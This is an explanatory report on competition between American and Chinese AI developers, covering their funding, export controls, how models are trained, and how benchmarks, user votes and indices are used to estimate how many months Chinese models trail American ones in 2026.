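# Competition between American and Chinese AI developers, and what a breakthrough by a newcomer could change

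## The developers and what it means to lead

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all the world's most capable AI models. Most of these are large language models, programs that work with text and computer code and can now carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. As of December 2026, three American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, hold the top places on broad measures of capability. Chinese developers are some months behind and usually charge less. Investors and governments want to know whether that order will last, and in particular whether a company outside the top three could upset it by finding something the others lack.

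In this report, a *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given date, and the *leading group* is the set of developers whose models rank highest. A *newcomer* is any developer, of any country, that was outside the leading group before the release in question, so a large company such as Alibaba or Meta counts as one. A *fast follower* reproduces a leader's capability soon after it appears, usually at lower cost. The *lag* is the time a follower takes to reach a level of capability after a leader does.

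### The American developers

The American field is small. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) lists three companies that began as model makers (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and a handful of technology giants that began making models later, chiefly Google but also Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, ended the day worth $1.27 trillion and had about 5,300 staff at the last count, according to Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026). It is a public benefit corporation (The Irish Times, *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026), so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

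OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the same legal form but remains private and plans to list in 2027. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 and another $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Google can fund its Gemini models from its established advertising and cloud business.

These companies have financial ties that a ranking doesn't show. Google and Amazon are major investors in Anthropic, as International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Race Toward IPOs in High-Stakes AI Public Market Debut* notes, although both also build competing models. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft promised Anthropic $15 billion in November 2025, in a deal under which Anthropic would also buy computing capacity from Microsoft. Some of the money therefore goes back to the investors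 as payment for chips and data centres. OpenAI alone had committed more than $665 billion to such spending by July 2026, according to Deutscher.

### The Chinese developers

China has dozens of model makers, and their origins are more unusual. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, in 2019. It became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI models. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax, like Z.ai, is a listed start-up. Alibaba makes Qwen and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes Doubao, two of the most widely used models in China. Tencent, Baidu and Huawei have their own model families. Companies with no obvious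 reason to build a model keep joining them, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares the trend to Apple, DoorDash and a video-game studio each starting a language model from scratch.

The Chinese start-ups are small by American standards. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot together earn about $2 billion a year, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Moonshot was seeking a valuation of $30 billion and DeepSeek one of $59 billion, while the stock market valued Z.ai at $80 billion. The three figures add up to less than a seventh of Anthropic's value on its first day of trading.

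The same is true of the two countries overall. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts Chinese spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at about $139 billion, compared with roughly $800 billion of data-centre investment in the United States. Chinese companies pay for it with share sales and bank loans, while the largest American companies have turned to selling bonds.

The state is a growing source of money for Chinese AI developers, though not yet the main one. DeepSeek took its first outside investment in June 2026, raising more than $7 billion. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share, and Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the largest backers, according to Dina's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026). A second round in October raised nearly $16 billion, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that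 some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. State investors supplied about 27% of that money, up from 2% of the first round, according to 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese portal's summary of the same reporting. The state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom are among the investors listed in company records, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Rhodium Group had predicted in September that state investment would go to chips more than to model developers. A state contribution of over $4 billion to one developer a month later does not fit that prediction well, although it is a single case.

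### Open and closed release

The two groups also differ in how they release their models. The leading American developers mostly keep theirs closed, so customers send requests over the internet and never hold the model itself. Many Chinese developers publish *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. CAISI, for instance, downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers without dealing with Z.ai. An open-weight release wins users quickly and nobody can recall it, but other companies can sell access to the model and keep the revenue. The divide is not strictly national, since Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai all have closed models alongside their open ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

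### How far the governments direct them

Neither the American nor the Chinese government runs its country's leading AI companies. Both intervene mainly to control who else can have the technology, usually through *export controls*, which limit selling or giving access to chips, equipment or models abroad. The US government restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and in June 2026 it briefly applied the same approach to models by barring foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's two strongest models.

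Beijing controls the movement of companies and know-how more tightly. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, and in June new rules tightened control of overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data. The Straits Times reports that officials then called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models, including unreleased ones.

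The controls that China's commerce ministry proposed in October were milder than those talks implied. They cover 23 AI technologies but exempt access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, along with anything already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The outright bans are narrower, applying for example to the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to continue releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported, citing an account affiliated with state television. So the Chinese state can now control whether its developers' models go abroad,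 and so far it has allowed them to.

### How a large model is made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A computer combines these numbers with a piece of text to calculate which word fragment, or *token*, is likely to come next. The numbers are random at first. In *pretraining*, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Predicting well requires grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, which the model acquires during pretraining.

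A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Post-training* teaches it to do so. The developer first trains the model on examples of good answers. Next, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task many times, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

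*Compute*, the computing power that goes into training, testing and running models, enters at every stage. For pretraining a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters in use for each token, and D the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Post-training adds to the bill, and so do the many trial runs that precede a big one and the daily work of serving customers.

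Developers use data as text for pretraining and as tasks, examples and judgements for post-training. *Distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, spares a follower much of the cost of producing good examples. Methods determine how much capability a developer gets from its compute. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods and data that gives the same capability for less compute, and *effective compute* is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Halving the operations needed for a given result therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Staff find these improvements and choose which experiments to run with limited compute. *Automated AI research*, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI systems, would let a developer use compute to do some of the staff's work.

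Companies with little compute have to choose where to use it. According to 虎嗅网, Moonshot concentrated on pretraining with Kimi K3, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, after previously relying more on distillation and reinforcement learning. Z.ai did more post-training on an unchanged base model, while DeepSeek worked on making its infrastructure more efficient and looked into designing its own chips.

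### What "leading" can mean

When people say that a company or country leads in AI they may mean any of several things, and the answers differ.

Leading usually means having the best *released* model. Developers and outside testers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. One weakness of public benchmarks is that developers can train for them, knowingly or not. *Held-out benchmarks*, such as CAISI's PortBench, use private questions. PortBench requires a model to rewrite command-line tools in another programming language.

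The most capable model may be one the public cannot use, because developers finish models before releasing them and sometimes hold them back. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos, which is unusually good at breaking into software, only to selected organisations. Outsiders can rank only the models they can test, so a public ranking may omit the real leader and would not show a secret advance in either country.

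Chinese developers have the stronger claim to lead on cost. The Straits Times describes GLM-5.2 as close to the top American models at a fraction of the price.

It is harder to tell who leads in use. American developers are far ahead in revenue, but Gul reports that Xiaomi's MiMo series reached nearly a fifth of all tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among many companies' models, within twelve months of its launch in 2025. That share is a poor measure of overall use, because OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most users do, and the big American companies sell largely through their own channels.

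The last sense of leading is having more compute. It is the clearest, because the United States is investing several times as much as China, but it measures a country's means of leading more than whether it actually leads.

### What counts as a breakthrough

A *breakthrough* is an advance in method that raises capability, or lowers its cost, much faster than the usual pace of improvement. Three kinds of breakthrough affect a ranking of developers in different ways.

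A breakthrough can be a cheaper way to achieve a known capability. The standard example is R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. Such an advance pushes prices down and can frighten investors in the incumbents, but it may not change which model is the best in the world.

Who gains from a better method depends on how long it stays private. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT series on it. Suppose a newcomer has a sixth of a leader's compute and finds a method that gets eight times as much from each operation. While the method stays secret, the newcomer has a third more effective compute than the leader. Once the leader copies it, the leader again has six times as much as the newcomer.

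**A developer can lead by having a capability that nobody else has.** Rivals cannot offer it at any price until they work out how to match it. Mythos came close to this in the spring of 2026, and AsiaOne reports that it prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions. But its lead depended on the test. In CAISI's results, an early version scored 57% on a benchmark of building software exploits, compared with 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 did at least as well on a separate set of hacking challenges.

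### Main events, January 2025 to December 2026

DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026) covers the arrival of Kimi K3. The other entries come from reports named earlier.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | AsiaOne |
| During 2025 | Xiaomi releases its first MiMo models | Gul |
| December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 | CAISI |
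| 8 January 2026 | Z.ai lists in Hong Kong | CAISI |
| February 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI |
| April 2026 | China orders Meta to undo its purchase of Manus | The Straits Times |
| June 2026 | China tightens its rules on overseas technology deals | The Straits Times |
| June 2026 | The US bars foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos | The Straits Times |
| June 2026 | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 Sol | Deutscher |
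| 16 June 2026 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 with open weights | CAISI |
| June 2026 | Meituan releases LongCat 2.0, trained only on Chinese chips | Gul |
| July 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 with open weights | DIGITIMES |
| September 2026 | The US and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI | AsiaOne |
| 16 October 2026 | China proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies | AsiaOne |
| 5 November 2026 | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber | Deutscher |
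| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic lists on the Nasdaq | Cameron |

### Five views of what comes next

People who follow this contest disagree about what will decide it. Some think that computing power keeps American developers ahead, because whoever has the most chips benefits most from better methods. Others think that followers close every gap within months, since ideas, staff and model outputs all reach competitors. Some think that a newcomer's breakthrough can overturn the ranking, as R1 seemed to have done for a few weeks. Others expect the first developer to automate AI research to pull away, with each improvement speeding up the next. And some think that first place matters less than wide use, and that the country whose models run in the most offices, factories and phones will gain the most.

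## How far Chinese models are behind American ones

Estimates from 2026 of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones range from near parity to nine months. Stanford University's AI Index, using figures from March, found that the gap had "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

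Estimates of the gap differ mostly because authors choose different tests and convert score differences into months in different ways. On broad sets of hard tests, the best Chinese models were probably between four and eight months behind American ones for most of the year. The gap narrowed in the middle of the year and widened in November. Part of the widening that people noticed in October came from a change in the tests.

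### How CAISI measures ability

CAISI uses *item response theory*, a statistical method borrowed from school examinations. When many students answer the same questions, statisticians can use the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate both each student's ability and each question's difficulty. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

It begins by running each model on the tests. For DeepSeek V4 Pro these covered five domains: cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Every model *i* has an unknown ability θᵢ and every task *j* an unknown difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

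pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer then searches for the set of abilities and difficulties that best fits all the results. Each domain has the same weight, and so does each benchmark within a domain, so a domain with thousands of questions counts no more than one with fifty.

CAISI then converts the abilities to a point scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) Finally, it plots the models' scores against their release dates and fits one trend line to the most capable American models and another to the most capable Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. The chart for DeepSeek V4 used 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

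DeepSeek V4 Pro came out at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260, each give or take 28. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. Take a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, so that its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5 has odds of 14 to 1 on the same task and solves it about 93% of the time. (A lead of exactly 400 points would give 10 to 1, or 91%.)

The same lead produces a much larger gap in success rates on harder tasks than on easier ones. GPT-5.5 succeeds about 60% of the time on tasks where DeepSeek V4 succeeds 10% of the time, but it can add only four or five percentage points where DeepSeek V4 already succeeds 95% of the time. A benchmark full of easy tasks will therefore make two quite unequal models look alike.

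### What it found for DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the frontier. CAISI found that the model performed like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

Two months later CAISI found that, overall, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025 that was six months older. In cyber security it matched Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. A model's lag can therefore vary with the kind of work.

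The scores below are percentages from the two evaluations.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting software tools) | Private | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 79 | 63 | 46 | – | – |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 | 32 |
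| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | Public | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 | 73 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 87 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | Public | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 | 90 |

On PortBench the Chinese models are more than thirty points behind GPT-5.5. They are within six points of it on GPQA, and both beat Opus 4.6 on the mathematics test. The bottom three rows alone would make the race look nearly level.

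One explanation is that Chinese developers train for the public tests. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, while CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

But GPT-5.4 mini, in the last column, doesn't fit that explanation well. It is a small, cheap American model, and its scores follow almost the same pattern as DeepSeek V4's. It does nearly as well as GPT-5.5 at fixing software faults and far worse on PortBench. Unless OpenAI also trained it for the public tests, much of the pattern must come from the tests themselves, some of which no longer separate good models from excellent ones. The hacking challenges support this reading, because CAISI has made them public and the gap on them is still as wide as on PortBench.

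The fall in the estimated gap from eight months to six between the two evaluations is also less informative than it looks. GLM-5.2 did no better than DeepSeek V4 on PortBench and was only a point or two ahead on the public tests of software and science. Its clearest gain was in hacking. CAISI also changed its tests between the evaluations. The July results leave out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 had been far behind, and add a test of building software exploits. Real progress probably accounts for some of the fall, but the figures don't show how much is due to the change of tests.

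### Doubts about the CAISI figures

CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in whether its limits on chip sales to China appear to work. Outsiders cannot check the scores on PortBench, the test on which the Chinese models do so badly, because they cannot inspect its questions.

CAISI replies that it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance and did not pick them by their results. It also ran DeepSeek V4 with the settings that DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check its set-up. For GLM-5.2, it used a special prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics tests. The scores would have been 5–10% lower without that prompt, so its use is some evidence that CAISI was not trying to make the Chinese models look bad.

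Fixing the tests in advance prevents an evaluator from dropping those whose results it dislikes, but it does not show that the original choice was fair. For instance, weighting five domains equally makes hacking a fifth of the total, and a government agency may care more about hacking than most users do. The best support for CAISI's finding comes from ARC-AGI-2, a test built by the ARC Prize Foundation, which is not part of the government. The gap on that test is as large as on PortBench.

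A model's score can also depend on the token limit for each attempt. CAISI gives every model the same limit per task, one million tokens on PortBench and the hacking challenges and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, and weights different kinds of token differently. A model that reasons at greater length may reach the limit before it finishes. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, lets each reasoning model write as much as its developer permits. This helps models that need many tokens to reach an answer, and the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) argues in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is one of them.

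No text budget is neutral for comparing models. An equal budget shows which model does more with the same amount of text, while an open-ended budget comes closer to showing what each model can do at its best. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, budgets and the software that runs the model.

### Turning scores into months

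The research group Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks by a method like CAISI's, and also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. That average uses data only through December 2025, so it doesn't cover the releases that people argued about in 2026.

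According to a more recent figure from Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This figure includes open American models and leaves out closed Chinese ones, but people often use it as a measure of China's position because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

Even for one Chinese model on one index, the lag can vary by months depending on which American model it is measured from. Leading models improve in jumps, and a follower's score usually falls between two of theirs. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's scale. That was above the 150.0 of GPT-5, from August 2025, and below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore more than eight months behind if measured from GPT-5, and five months behind if measured from Gemini 3 Pro.

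Fitting a smooth line through each country's best models, as CAISI does, avoids that choice. Scaling01 prefers this method because it also shows whether the gap is growing. But the line responds slowly to sudden changes, so if a Chinese developer had broken the trend, the fitted lag would not show it for a while.

Scaling01 applied both methods to Kimi K3 just after its release in July. The results also depended on whose scores went in:

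| Scores used for Kimi K3 | Lag from neighbouring models | Lag from trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch's index | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The Epoch score was provisional, since scaling01 calculated it from the few results then available. Still, by either method, the lag is at least twice as long on Epoch's index as on the Artificial Analysis index. According to scaling01, this is because agent tasks and short programming problems, which Kimi K3 was good at, made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

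Estimates also differ for the two models that CAISI tested. A chart by yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis scores to measure how long after the first closed model each open-weight model reached the same level. It puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, where CAISI found eight, and GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind, where CAISI found six. CAISI's gaps are roughly two to four times as long. The largest gap on the chart is almost ten months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

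All these figures are backward-looking. They measure how long ago an American developer reached the present Chinese level. A forward-looking lag is the time until a Chinese developer reaches the present American level. The two are equal if both countries improve at the same steady rate, but the forward-looking lag is longer if the leader is speeding up. Scaling01's trend line for China reaches the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. Moonshot's own, steeper line reaches it in late December 2026, between eight and nine months after the announcement. These forecasts depend on the trends continuing, but the forward-looking lag is the relevant measure for someone deciding how long an American advantage will last.

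### Votes and percentages

The estimates that show the smallest gap are rarely given in months. China Daily reports Stanford's estimate that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. That figure is based on votes on the Arena website, where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, on a scale like chess ratings.

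Only the differences between scores on such a scale are meaningful. The top models score around 1,500, so a lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, and the leader would win about 56% of direct comparisons. If the site added 1,000 to every score, the same lead would shrink to 1.6%, but the leader would still win about 56% of the time. The win rate is therefore a better measure of the gap than the percentage difference in scores.

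By August the American lead in user votes had almost gone. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max entered the ranking at 1496, against 1509 for Claude Fable 5, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A 13-point gap means users preferred the American model about 52% of the time. Five weeks later Qwen3.8-Max had fallen to 1480, probably because more votes had come in, and the best Chinese model was Kimi K3 at 1489, in twelfth place and 18 points behind.

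Arena's 13-point gap and CAISI's 460-point gap measure different things, although 400 points stand for tenfold odds on both scales. CAISI estimates the odds that a model completes a hard task, while Arena estimates the odds that a user shown two answers prefers the model's. Both models can answer most everyday questions, so the votes depend on style, length and tone. IT之家 warns that the ranking reflects users' preferences and is not a test of absolute ability. Near parity on votes is good evidence that ordinary users would not notice much difference, but weak evidence about how the models compare on difficult work.

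Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, also expresses the gap as a percentage. It put the gap at 10–15% on average over the year before June 2026, then at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily reports a later Bloomberg Intelligence figure of about 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Neither outlet gives the formula behind the percentages, though ChinaTechNews mentions places in the ranking of LiveBench, a public benchmark, and GLM-5.2's first place in agentic coding.

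The trend in these numbers is somewhat informative, since one team presumably calculated them the same way each time. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because a percentage gap depends mostly on how hard the test is. DeepSeek V4's score is 6% lower than GPT-5.5's on GPQA but 44% lower on PortBench.

The state-owned China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months, or about one generation of models. His figure is an expert judgement rather than a measurement. In the same article, Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, said that the two countries' models had broadly comparable basic capabilities but that Chinese models were weaker at difficult reasoning and tool use. Yu's description fits the test results better than any single number for the gap does.

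### Artificial Analysis and its changing tests

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one of the most popular model rankings, is a weighted average of about ten tests on a scale from 0 to 100. When the company launched version 5 on 27 October 2026, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

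Artificial Analysis had replaced several tests in its index with harder ones and raised the weight of private questions and answers to 60%, so lower scores that day did not mean that any model had got worse. This was the index's fourth revision in about four months. Private material had made up 20% of the index in June, then 40% and 45% in two September versions. Artificial Analysis said the increases were meant to stop developers from gaming the results. It also dropped GPQA because the best models had nearly mastered it.

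The effect of a revision is clearest from pairs of models that Artificial Analysis scored both before and after it. The scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from the company's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), from April, and from Artificial Analysis in June. The July score for Kimi K3 comes from Artificial Analysis, and the September scores come from its announcement of version 4.3 and a post on the same day's results. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) gives GLM-5.3's score on version 5.

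| Same two models | American lead, older tests | American lead, newer tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 points (version 4.0) | 11 points (version 4.1) |
| Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | 3 points (version 4.1) | 6 points (version 4.3) |
| GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3 | 9 points (version 4.3) | 25 points (version 5) |

Every revision widened the American model's lead. The last widened it by far the most, raising GPT-6 Astra's score by four points and cutting GLM-5.3's from 44 to 32.

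This may well be evidence that the gap was always larger than the older tests could show, but it is not evidence that the gap grew. The new programming test, FrontierCode 2.0, grades a model on whether the person in charge of a software project would accept its changes, while the older tests mostly checked whether the program ran. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 46%, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28%. As 杨 points out, that was still slightly better than Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so even on a private test, not every American model beats every Chinese one.

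The widest difference appeared on a new set of scientific research tasks, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, according to 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Those tasks are public, so the Chinese model's low score, like its results on CAISI's hacking challenges, can't be explained by secret questions. It probably did badly because the tasks are long and require a model to get many steps right in a row. New tests are also useful because nobody has had time to train for them, but that advantage fades whether or not the questions are private.

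The index has weaknesses that could favour American models. It is almost entirely in English, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge a test of office work that makes up 15% of the total. The company uses three judges to limit the effect of each one's bias towards related models, but none of the three is Chinese. It is unclear how much this matters. Bias in the judging cannot explain the results on the scientific tasks, where a program checks the answers.

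The size of the gap also depends on which models it includes. The 12-point gap includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot had not yet released when version 5 appeared. Among models that people could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 led with 32 points, which made the gap 26 points. The 12-point figure is the right one for comparing countries, because a model does not have to be downloadable to show what its developer can do.

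Artificial Analysis seems to accept that its main index is a bad way to measure progress over time. With version 5, it introduced a separate Progress Index, which tracks capability on one continuous scale.

### Models that the public cannot use

Every lag given so far is measured from a model's release or announcement. Measuring from the day its developer finished it can change the result considerably. According to company documentation cited by scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, but the general public got no comparable model until Claude Fable 5 in June, which scaling01 puts at about the same level. A Chinese developer that reached this level in December 2026 would be six months behind the public release and almost ten months behind Anthropic's internal version.

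Scaling01 believes that American developers were holding back stronger models in July because of legal uncertainty about releasing them, and that Kimi K3 would not have looked like a rival if they had released them. This proved partly right, since by early September Artificial Analysis had Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at the top of its ranking, with GPT-6 Astra four points above OpenAI's previous best.

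Chinese developers have unreleased models too. But they have less reason to hold a finished model back, since a follower gains attention by releasing quickly, and scaling01 thinks they also spend less time on safety testing. If so, counting unreleased models would lengthen the lag, perhaps by a month or two. Developers rarely publish the internal dates needed to check this.

People with ordinary accounts have access to less of the American lead than CAISI measured in its July evaluation. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off, to see the most that the models could do. The public versions block some requests, especially in hacking and biology.

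### Whether the gap narrowed and then widened

There is good evidence that the gap narrowed in mid-2026. In April the best open-weight models were six points behind GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index. In July Kimi K3 was three points behind Claude Fable 5, and the gap would probably have been smaller if the index had not switched to tests that were harder on Chinese models. The American lead in user votes fell from about 40 points in March to 13 in August, and Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage estimates of the gap fell over the same months. CAISI's estimate also fell, from eight months to six, though CAISI had changed its tests.

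The gap did not close. Scaling01 estimates, from neighbouring models on Epoch's scale, that Kimi K3 is four to five months behind American models. That lag is unusually short, but it is still within the range that Epoch had recorded since 2023.

In September the American leaders were nine points ahead of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on version 4.3 of the index, up from three points in July. About three of the six added points came from the revised tests, and the rest came from new American models. By late October the lead on version 4.3 had fallen back to three points, probably because of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Then version 5 of the index replaced version 4.3, and the published gap rose to 12 points.

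Between 27 October and 8 December the gap grew from 12 points to 18, and this was a real change because the tests stayed the same. The top American score rose from 58 to 65, with Claude Fable 5.2, while the top Chinese score rose from 46 to 47, with MiniMax-M4. 虎嗅网, which gives these figures, also distinguishes this change from the effect of the switch to harder tests, and notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the first ten places. Its comparison with a gap of four points in January is less sound, because that figure comes from the older, easier tests.

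The 18-point gap is difficult to convert into months. GPT-6 Astra, which was in the ranking by 4 September, scored 57 on version 5. MiniMax-M4 appeared on 3 December and still scored ten points lower. The lag on these tests was therefore longer than three months, and probably much longer. This is consistent with Ahmed's warning of up to nine months, though the index does not confirm the exact number.

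Six weeks is also a short period. All three leading American developers released models in November, and a strong Chinese release could close much of the gap, as seems to have happened in October. Straight-line forecasts have done badly in this contest. In *Prediction*, Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extrapolated the shrinking gap between open and closed models to zero and forecast that an open model would draw level with the frontier on 3 December 2026. MiniMax-M4 came out that day, 18 points behind.

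## The view that computing power keeps American developers ahead

The United States has a much larger lead in computing power than in the quality of its models. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China. Yet for most of 2026 the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best American ones. Some people think the lead in compute produces the lead in models and will preserve it. In their view, a developer short of chips can copy its rivals and use its compute more efficiently, but these methods cannot make up for having a tenth as much compute.

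Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) makes the fullest case that computing power keeps American developers ahead. It concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute "probably can't fully make up for" the shortage, though a big advance in methods might change that. It also quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai, who said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. His remark carries some weight because Z.ai, as a newly listed Chinese company, has good reason to claim the opposite, although an executive who wants more chips also has a reason to sound worried.

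Anthropic shares this view, arguing that democracies can establish a commanding lead by 2028 if they tighten controls on compute and stop Chinese developers from distilling American models. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition, so its support adds little to the independent evidence.

### Why a tenfold shortage is hard to make up

Epoch AI finds that developers spend most of their compute on experiments, not on final training runs. Researchers test an idea on a small model and then on larger ones, because many ideas that help a small model do nothing for a big one. With ten times the compute, they can run ten times as many tests, or the same tests at ten times the size. A developer with more compute can also train a larger final model and serve more customers, then use the revenue to buy more chips. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI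 and Anthropic do, so they have much less AI income to spend on chips.

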